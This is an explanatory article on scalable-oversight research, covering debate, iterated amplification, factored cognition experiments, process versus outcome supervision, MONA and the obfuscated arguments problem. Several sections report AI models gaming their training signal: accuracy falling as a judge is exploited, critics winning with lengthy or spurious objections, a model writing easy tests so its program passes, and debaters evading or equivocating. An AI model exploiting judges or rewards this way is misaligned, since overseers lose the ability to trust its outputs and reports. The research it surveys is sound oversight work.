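# Ideas from AI debate and iterated amplification that shaped other alignment research

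## Debate and iterated amplification, and how far they have been used

Debate and iterated amplification are two proposed methods for scalable oversight, which aims to accurately supervise the training of AI systems on tasks too hard for an unaided human to judge. Researchers at OpenAI published a paper on each in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In iterated amplification (often shortened to IDA), a person answers questions with the help of many copies of a model, and a new model then learns to imitate the person and the copies working together. As far as public documents show, no developer has used either method in full to train a frontier model.

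### Why human approval stops working as a guide

A learning system needs a signal that separates better behaviour from worse. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute who won a game of Go, and a person can watch a car and judge whether it is driven well. But neither a program nor a person can evaluate the design of a city's transit system with much confidence, and waiting years to see how the system performs would be too slow for training. The usual solution is to train on a substitute that people can measure, such as whether users say they are satisfied. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained hard on such a measure may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

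A mild version of this problem occurs in Go. Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 debate paper and is now chief scientist of Resolution, an alignment research organisation, described it in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent, and picks up bad habits that make it lose badly to a strong player. A model trained with a human judge could similarly learn to exploit the judge if the judge's skill stays the same while the model improves.

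Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind observed reward hacking in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The reward came from a smaller judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and voted on whether the final answer was right. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. The trained model started slightly below the judge's own accuracy of about 67% and soon passed it. With further training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the true answers.

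### One round of iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues illustrate iterated amplification with the question of which of two designs for a public transit system is better. A person, H, cannot answer this in one step, so H asks the current model, X, a smaller question, such as how the total costs compare. After X answers, H asks another, perhaps about which riders each design serves badly, and continues up to a fixed number of subquestions. H then weighs the replies and writes an answer. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for H and the copies of X working together. The original question and the joint answer become a training example, from which X learns to produce such answers in one step, without H.

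In the next round, H consults a better X, which improves their joint answers and gives X something better to imitate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering with access to a model M, and describes the procedure as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). At the start, X answers at random, so H effectively works alone. X first learns to answer easy questions as H does, which lets H answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones. To save human time, a second model learns to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the replies.

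The process resembles the way AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, but OpenAI pointed out that AlphaGo Zero strengthened an existing training signal, while amplification has to build one. In amplification, only H's choices about how to combine the pieces, including value judgments, define a good answer.

If the imitation were perfect, X would answer after one round as H would alone, and after two rounds as H would with several helpers who each answer like H alone. After three rounds, those helpers would have helpers of their own. If everyone asks five subquestions, a tree reaching six levels below the first person contains 19,531 people, though nobody has to assemble them. Christiano described the limit of this process in 2016 and called it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained it on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI alignment research,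 using the example of choosing a holiday. You ask where to go, one copy of you looks up flight prices, another looks up climates, another checks travel restrictions, and each copy can pass parts of its job to further copies. The case for trusting the tree is that it consists entirely of humans trying to give a good answer. This argument applies to the ideal tree, which nobody can build and which the trained model only approximates.

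Iterated amplification works only if people can split hard questions into parts that others can answer separately, and if errors don't accumulate from level to level. Later experiments tested the first condition under the name factored cognition. On the second, Christiano and colleagues found that X always lagged behind the team it was imitating, and that the team lost a little more accuracy at each extra level, because each correct answer depended on several correct answers from the level below. The loss was slight in their toy tasks. But if a question needs five independent subanswers, each right 95% of the time, the combined answer is right about 77% of the time.

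### One debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) also used a holiday as their example. Two agents, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer to the judge. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge then picks a winner, whose reward equals the loser's loss. In training, the model plays this game against itself many times. Afterwards it can answer questions directly, without a debate.

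The exchange about Alaska and Bali covered only some of the relevant considerations. The full case is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one branch of it. In Barnes's explanation of why one branch can be enough, one debater knows the whole tree and the other searches it for a flaw. If a capable opponent picks the branch most likely to contain a flaw and the point at its end turns out to be sound, that is evidence about the entire tree. A weak or lazy opponent provides no such evidence, so how informative a single transcript is depends on the quality of the opposition. This reasoning depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical matter that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

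They also offered an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The argument replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as questions get longer. If H answers questions directly, it can solve the problems in the class P, which are quick to solve. If a model proposes a solution x and H only checks it, together they can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. When Alice debates a question q against Bob, she wins only if there is some x such that, for every reply y he could make, H(q, x, y) comes out in her favour. This game reaches a harder class, and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer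 can solve with a manageable amount of memory and unlimited time.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes lie below 2³⁰, which is a little over a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob points again, and after thirty halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract counts and test whether that number is prime.

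But an honest Alice needs the right count at every split, and Bob needs to know which half is wrong. The theorem assumes they can do this, because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power and limits only the judge. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" for that reason. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the honest side has to be able to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. Even very strong real debaters can fall short of that, so an honest one may suspect a flaw in an argument and be unable to find it.

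### The experiments of 2018

The debate experiment in *AI safety via debate* used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from six pixels picked at random, and it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one had to defend the true digit and the other a false one. Each declared its digit, then they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time, and the honest debater won 85.2% of the time.

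The judge alone chooses among ten digits, while the debate judge chooses between two. To make the comparison fair, Irving and colleagues had the honest player face all nine possible lies and counted a single successful lie as a loss. When the liar did not have to commit to a lie in advance and could change its story during the game, the honest player's win rate fell sharply, to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake one, a restriction that people arguing in words do not have. They also learned nothing, since a search program with full access to the judge picked their moves. In a version with people, two players argued in ordinary language over whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult, but they based this only on informal play.

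Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points and applying a shuffle of 64 items up to 64 times over. Finding where an item lands after 40 shuffles, for example, can be split into finding where it lands after 20, then finding where an item in that position lands after 20 more. The model was trained without correct answers to the full problems, yet it learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. Generating the training data roughly doubled the computation per question.

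No human took part. A hand-written program split each task into smaller ones, and a clean split was always available. The paper acknowledges that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". They do show that the training loop can be stable while its target keeps changing, which was in doubt at the time.

### Where things stood in October 2026

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving outlines the leading labs' alignment plans as character training, some version of scalable oversight, and a lot of monitoring. The oversight is looser than either debate or amplification as proposed in 2018. He believes companies have trained reasoning models against "models' self-critique" ever since OpenAI's o1, though he is not certain because he was not at a lab in that period. A model judges the result of a task, and its judgment becomes a training signal.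 This extends training to fuzzier tasks, but he expects it to break down eventually. Like debate, self-critique uses AI to help with the judging, but it has no opponent rewarded for exposing what the judge would miss. It also lacks amplification's repeated process of building on a human's answers to answer harder questions.

The closest thing to debate training on a capable model is the other half of the Kenton experiment. One model played both Alice, who solved a maths problem, and Bob, who saw her solution and wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times, and each player's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer than in training without Bob, and accuracy held near its peak instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. Training on the true answers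 reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The steady accuracy matters more than the two points. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy falls after a peak will probably be trained past it. But the result required a limit of 150 words or fewer to keep the game balanced. When Bob could write as much as he liked, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues saw accuracy rise while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the set-ups differed because the starting model in the Wells experiment could already solve most of its easier maths problems. They think this is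 why Wells and colleagues deliberately weakened the model by capping the length of its reasoning.

This still differs considerably from the 2018 protocol because Bob defends no answer of his own, the judge is a model, and most of the runs had only two turns. In the complexity argument, a solution and one critique correspond to the second level above P, far below PSPACE. Irving doubts that current models could get much higher. He said that people can argue for hours over dozens of points, but models that try to reason back and forth lose accuracy after a couple of turns and then break down. Kenton and colleagues did find that a third turn, in which Alice rebuts the critique, made up for a weaker judge. But no one has shown a trained model gaining steadily from long debates, which give the theory its power.

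The other open question is whether debate helps judges reach the right answer. Tests between 2022 and 2025 gave mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and much less reliably otherwise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human judges with AI ones. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main debate condition, each person picked the statement they thought was true, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

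The gain is real but modest. Random guessing would score 50%, and the debate group happened to start about ten points below the comparison group, so part of its rise may be regression to the mean. Pooling several people's post-debate votes, weighted by confidence, gave a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges showed no consistent pattern. Without any planted prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0% (narrowly missing statistical significance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

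Carro and colleagues take this as a warning about training pipelines that use weaker AI judges, as Kenton and colleagues' did. Both results can be right. Carro and colleagues measured whether reading a debate immediately improves a judge's answer, without training any models, and several of their AI judges already knew most of the answers. Kenton and colleagues measured whether a judge holds up over a long training run in which a model learns to fool it. A critic may help little at first and a lot after thousands of training steps. Maths may also suit a critic better than disputed facts about obscure technology, since a critic can point to a wrong step in a calculation. Neither result shows what would happen with human judges in a training run, because neither team tried that.

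In 2026, debate is an active research method with one encouraging training result, while amplification has no comparable publicly reported run on a frontier-class model. Any larger effect they have had must have come through their ideas, and such influence is easy to exaggerate. Christiano and colleagues themselves called amplification very similar to Expert Iteration, an earlier method for learning board games, so a technique that looks like amplification may only share an earlier source with it. Barnes credited Christiano with amplification and Irving with debate and described them as "kind of the same group", so an idea passing between them is weak evidence of wider influence. Because a citation shows only that an author knew of an idea, it helps to ask where each idea was first stated, who took it up, and which experiment, training method or plan would have looked different without it.

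## Factored cognition experiments and supervision of reasoning steps

The amplification experiments of 2018 used puzzles that a program could split cleanly into parts, so they did not show whether people can split the questions they care about. Ought, a donor-funded research lab, worked on that problem for several years under the name factored cognition. Its experiments with people gave weak results, but researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Ought later used parts of the idea in training language models.

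### What amplification needs from people

Ought's *Factored Cognition* page introduces the idea with a tree of human copies, like HCH, in which everyone has only 15 minutes at a computer. Working alone, you could look up facts and weigh a few considerations in that time, but you could not learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a research question in it. If 100 copies help you and 100 more help each of them, the tree does about 2,500 hours of work. The factored cognition hypothesis is that trees like this can do hard intellectual work, even though most of the people in them don't know what the work is for.

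Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, call a subtask self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the broader task. For example, a person should be able to solve a piece of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics. This standard is stricter than ordinary division of labour, because in most real teams everyone knows what they are working on.

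Amplification depends on the factored cognition hypothesis because it trains on recorded examples of people thinking, and thousands of ten-minute examples are far easier to collect than a few ten-year ones. Ought wrote that recording explicit actions in narrow contexts was the only concrete way it knew to turn deliberation into training data. If some kinds of thinking can't be split into short pieces, HCH can't do them at any size. A model trained to imitate HCH would then be less capable than models trained in other ways, and developers would have a strong reason to use those instead, regardless of safety.

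### Ought's experiments with people

Ought (2018) described two web apps it was building for these tests. Mosaic had participants work through a tree of questions, with each person seeing only one question. Relay let people invent their own ways of dividing a problem. The idea for Relay came from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper.

The relay ran from September to November 2018 and used problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that require both insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a shared code editor, then passed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Over 48 hours of total work, 103 programmers attempted 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay averaged 72 minutes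 per problem, so it probably worked on many of them for about as long as one person would have needed, without solving them. But Goldhaber and Evans ran no controlled comparison, and the players had little practice.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. It failed, probably because of one faulty line of code that was still there when the last player took over. Finding the bug required understanding both the problem and the program, which was too much for a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled opening some problems and finding a ten-page document that had no clear next step and could take the whole turn to read. The best turns began with a clear task that a player could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

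Goldhaber later said that he learned little about the larger hypothesis from the experiment, because he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame. Another limitation is that the experiment tested short working time much more than isolation from context, since relay players could see the original problem and everything written so far, if they had time to read it.

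*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders et al., Ought, 2020) tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can together tell a true claim from a false one. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations to rebut each step. Participants saw a single step, without the review, and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true given the evidence shown. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if all its steps passed.

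Ought analysed 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with 2,722 judgments in total. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims, for an overall accuracy of 69%. One level of argument gave 65%, and Ought did not claim that the difference was real.

Those figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the data. The best setting for the two-level arguments was an odd one, in which a step failed if its harshest judge rated it below 23%. Under a more natural rule, which required a fairly low judgment from each group to exceed 50%, accuracy dropped to 59%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

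Under the more natural rule, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. The rebutting expert often couldn't help, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing. In one case, the reviewer was glad that a film banned in China was spreading, and the false claim was that he was glad its political statement was spreading. Nothing in the review supported that claim, but no sentence contradicted it either. Ought concluded that rebuttals should include explanations, steps should be simpler, and trees should be larger.

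Ought acknowledged that the experiment was limited because its employees wrote the claims, were instructed to pick claims that suited two-level arguments, and knew what the experiment was for. It hoped to show later that a five-level tree beats a two-level one, which amplification would need. Evans told other alignment researchers that the work was meant to teach them about the viability of amplification, debate and related approaches without using machine learning. The experiment showed that judges working in isolation can catch some bad arguments, but it did not show that adding levels helps.

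### How a split question loses its context

One of the false claims makes a short example if it is turned into a question: are the activists in this film high-school students? Suppose the person in charge can't read the whole review and asks two helpers for quotations:

1. How does the review describe the activists? *As "rich kids angry at their parents".*
2. How does it describe the film? *As "a movie about slumming brats".*
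3. Given those two answers, are the activists in high school? *Probably.*

The answer is wrong even though everyone did their job properly. The reviewer uses "kids" to mean immature adults in their twenties, and mentions elsewhere that one of them has graduated from college. Ought described the general pattern with probabilities. If S is the false claim, q a short quotation and t the full text, then P(S | q) is above 0.6 and P(S | q, t) is below 0.1. A fourth question, about the characters' ages or schooling, would have corrected the answer. But someone would only ask it if they already suspected that "kids" was a figure of speech, and the person who saw the word in isolation had no reason to. The missing fact is in one place in this review, but in others the evidence was spread across two paragraphs in which no sentence conveyed much alone.

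A similar tradeoff appears with language models. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) compared three ways of getting a model to answer questions: reasoning in one continuous text (a "chain of thought"), writing subquestions and answering them all in the same text, and answering each subquestion in a separate context before combining the results. The paper measured accuracy and faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning really accounts for the answer. For example, a model may ignore the reasoning it has written, or slant it towards an answer chosen for some unstated reason.

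Answering subquestions in separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning and the worst accuracy, and the intermediate method was in the middle on both. Isolation probably explains both effects. A model that sees only a subquestion can't slant its reply towards a preferred answer to the main question, but it also can't use the main question to work out what the subquestion means. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model on four tasks, so the size of the trade-off for other models and tasks is uncertain. Still, theirs is the clearest result in favour of factored cognition as a safety measure, and they treat decomposition as worth some loss of accuracy.

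### Summarising books from the bottom up

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied decomposition to summarising whole books. A person has to read a novel to judge a summary of it, and they calculated that collecting human feedback this way would cost over 50 times as much per example. So they cut each book into short passages and trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise them. The model then summarised the joined summaries, and this was repeated until one summary covered the whole book. The model also saw the preceding summaries, which gave it context for later passages.

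People trained the model at each level by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text it directly summarized, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries. They could therefore supervise work on books they had never read.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, ratings that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. Full-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage because errors accumulated from one stage to the next. Training on the upper levels of the tree didn't help. A model trained only on the first branch did about as well as one trained on the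 whole tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than its predecessor.

The film-review problem recurred. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues thought that a learned method of splitting might reduce such errors, though they doubted it would fix them all. A slow build-up of resentment may consist of details too small to include in any chapter summary, and in a mystery an early detail may matter only at the end.

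Wu and colleagues wrote that amplification directly inspired their approach, and they called their method a specific instance of it with a fixed way of splitting tasks. They cited Ought's argument experiment only for the open question of which natural tasks can be split. Paul Christiano, one of the founders of the amplification programme, helped manage the team, so the work is more a continuation of that programme than a case of an outside group adopting its ideas. Researchers in language processing had already been breaking up long documents, and some splitting was unavoidable because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). Amplification added a reason to supervise each level separately, which was that nobody had to judge the whole task. Unlike in the original proposal, the model never learned to choose its own subtasks, and no one trained a further model to summarise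 a book in a single step.

### Ought's case for supervising process

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun restated Ought's purpose in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought (2022) placed machine learning systems on a spectrum, from those in which training adjusts every part to improve a final score to those in which people understand what each part does and supervise it directly. Engineers could not practise the James Webb Space Telescope's real deployment, so they trusted it to unfold correctly because they understood its modules and the deployment plan. A literature review can work the same way. To find out whether iron supplements would help you, you clarify the question, look for studies, check each one's population, design and risk of bias, and combine those that pass.

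They argued that outcomes often arrive too late to train on, and that a capable enough system will eventually game whatever people measure. The same two concerns originally motivated amplification. Their work links directly to factored cognition, because they called reducing long tasks to meaningful short ones the fundamental problem in building such systems.

Proponents of process-based systems acknowledged that training a system end to end nearly always improves any single metric, and that computer vision and language processing had both abandoned structured systems for that reason. They hoped that process-based systems might preserve themselves by rejecting changes that made their parts harder to understand. One commenter asked why the people running such a system would keep that rule under strong pressure to optimise for results. Later events have mostly supported the commenter's doubt.

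Ought based the architecture of Elicit, an assistant for reviewing research literature, on supervising reasoning processes. Ought moved the idea from experiments into a product but left out amplification's central claim, that repeating the process can take a system beyond its supervisors. Elicit runs a workflow that people designed and could in principle carry out themselves. Ought said that most of the idea was not new and gave credit primarily to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind.

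### Right answers and right steps in mathematics

Seven months later, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step, which they called trace error. One model, asked how many face masks a man uses every two days, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12.

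Much of the comparison concerned reward models, which score solutions so that a system can pick the best of many or learn from the scores. After each step, an outcome reward model estimates the probability that the solution will end in the right answer, while a process reward model estimates the probability that every step so far is correct. To train the process reward model, people marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 labelled steps. At test time, the system generated 96 solutions per problem and selected one either by a vote among them or by using a reward model.

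| How the model was trained | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
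| Rewarded by an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Supervising steps greatly improved the reasoning but made little difference to the answers. The last row complicates the case for process supervision. That model learned from no human judgments of steps and no human-written solutions beyond five examples in its prompt, yet its steps were nearly as sound as those of the models that did. The outcome reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the final answer internally. They warned that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. If the outcome is user satisfaction, for example, manipulating the user can be an effective way to achieve it. The step-error figures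 are also noisy, since the two raters who checked each solution often disagreed.

"Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback" credited its process–outcome framing to Ought's post and described its work as extending the results on amplification to natural language. Ought had credited Uesato, the paper's first author, so influence ran in both directions. A separate source was DeepMind's research on tampering, where an AI system corrupts its own feedback. In 2020 Uesato had worked on training methods that reward an action for how good it looks to a supervisor, so that the system gains no reward by changing the supervisor's later opinions. Li and colleagues, working on maths reasoning, had already built a verifier that checked individual steps by matching intermediate numbers. Step-level checking therefore came partly from outside amplification, but the safety argument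 for it came largely from people around Christiano, Ought and DeepMind.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared labels on reasoning steps with labels on outcomes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found a clear advantage for step labels. They trained reward models on the same solutions and varied only the labels. A large process reward model, standing in for human labellers, produced the step labels and one set of outcome labels. The other outcome labels came from checking final answers. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. According to *TextualVerifier* (2025), process supervision reached 78.2% on MATH.

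The size of step supervision's advantage over outcome supervision depends on which outcome labels are used. Labels from the large model worked noticeably better than checking answers, because an answer check rewards solutions that are right by luck. Lightman and colleagues considered the large model's labels the fairer baseline, but invited readers to decide for themselves. Their work is linked to factored cognition mainly through Uesato's paper. OpenAI had been training verifiers on maths solutions since 2021, and scoring each step was a natural way to improve them, whatever one thought of amplification.

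### Outcome rewards take over, and step approval returns

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-R1 to reason mainly by rewarding correct final results. Rewarding individual reasoning steps had for a while looked like the way forward for reasoning models, but DeepSeek listed process reward models, which score those steps, among its unsuccessful attempts. Outside maths, it was hard to define a single step, and hard to decide whether a step was correct without expensive human labels. When a model did the judging, the system being trained learned to exploit it. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions, which is close to how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs.

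Later work mostly supports this diagnosis. *VeriGate* (2026) describes systems that raise their step scores by exploiting quirks of the reward model, without reasoning any better. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), step-level reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than an ordinary language model prompted to criticise each step. Outcome rewards avoid much of this when a program can check the answer, and reasoning models improved fastest on those tasks.

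Step checking is still used in 2026, in more specialised forms. *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols in biology, judging each step and the protocol as a whole. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the surprising finding in Uesato's results into a training method. A model is rewarded only for its final verdict on whether a solution is correct, and it gets better at checking steps because doing so helps it reach the right verdict. No one has to label the steps, but the method needs tasks where bad steps produce bad outcomes.

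Language-model agents make the problem harder because they take long sequences of actions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a given action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. That gives feedback at every step, but the feedback is still about outcomes, so the safety argument no longer applies. The paper proposes breaking an agent's work into components with declared input and output types, and checking each step with a program that a model can't persuade. Such a check reliably catches steps that break their component's rules, but it is much less useful against steps that follow the rules and are still bad ideas.

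In 2025, Google DeepMind returned to the original safety argument with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for the rewards r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} and so on, so training reinforces early actions that set up later cheating. MONA instead rewards the action with only r_t + a_t, where a_t is an overseer's advance judgment of how useful the action will be for the whole task.

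In one of DeepMind's experiments, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. Under MONA, the reward for the tests came only from the overseer's approval, so making them easy no longer increased it. MONA works even if the overseer never realizes that easy tests are a trick, as long as the overseer doesn't prefer them.

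*Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* treats MONA as a new name for an older idea, which it traces mainly to Christiano, by way of Holden Karnofsky. The argument is also close to the one Uesato and colleagues made about tampering. Unlike factored cognition, MONA does not require anyone to split a task into pieces that make sense out of context, which was the part that had gone worst in experiments. But MONA limits a system's capability, because the system can't discover a strategy whose value shows only in the results unless the overseer recognises its promise beforehand. Uesato and colleagues had raised this difficulty using the example of computer chip design, where measured power use and area are enough to train a system on outcomes, but judging each design decision takes detailed expert knowledge. They suggested using amplification and debate to give the overseer that understanding.

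## The obfuscated arguments problem

Two years before Uesato and colleagues suggested using debate in this way, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested it with human players at OpenAI. They found that a dishonest debater could win with a long argument whose flaw nobody in the debate could find, and they couldn't prevent this.

### Physics debates with human players

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran in the second half of 2019. People who understood physics stood in for the AI systems. One defended the right answer to a question, the other defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew little physics had to decide which answer was right.

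The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful use of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the task is to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water.) The team had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed how slinkies behaved but nobody could explain why. Its members didn't expect debate to settle claims that rest only on observation, and this limit became important later.

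At first, workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk judged the written exchanges. The team then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the method still didn't work reliably. So the researchers set a target of judges picking the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They stopped making statistical comparisons and instead repeatedly ran debates, found the trick that let the liar win, and changed the rules to block it. This was quick but produced little numerical evidence.

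### The cheating strategies and their repairs

In free-form debates, the liar's simplest trick was to evade questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or answering with new questions that steered the debate away from the weak part of the case. New rules addressed this by dividing the debate into rounds. In each round, both players support their answer with a few short claims (2 to 4, within 250 characters, in the rules of early 2020) and object to the other's claims. The next round deals only with one disputed objection. The last round is about a very narrow point, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

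*Debate update*, published by Barnes and Christiano in December 2020, listed further tricks and repairs. A dishonest player could make claims that were each correct but misleading together, which left the honest player, who had to attack a single claim, with nothing to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, called meta-debate, about which answer was better given everything in that round. They also asked judges which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true, because some claims, such as "the King of France is bald" when France has no king, have no clear truth value.

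Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In the ice debates, one player argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice with its air, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The liar switched to whichever meaning suited the point under attack, and the judge, who read only one narrow exchange, didn't notice.

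Barnes and colleagues answered this with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). This counts 5 twice. The honest debater can ask the saved copy whether "between" includes 5, and the copy can't tell which half of the argument is under attack. If it says no, the second count is wrong. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and adding the counts doesn't give the total. If it answers differently each time, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

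Barnes told AXRP that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but the tree of arguments was too large. The solution came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism for a complexity class. Human players can't be copied, so when an answer surprised the opponent, they had to backtrack and replay the debate or call in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game had no stable solution for models, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with another.

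In structured rounds, if a random draw decides which player picks the next point of dispute, a liar can return to the same question whenever the draw allows and keep the debate from ever reaching a point the judge understands. So Barnes and Christiano made players give up a small part of their score each time they chose. An honest player who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, because the debate will reach the mistake and the win will make up for the lost points. A liar facing an honest argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake.

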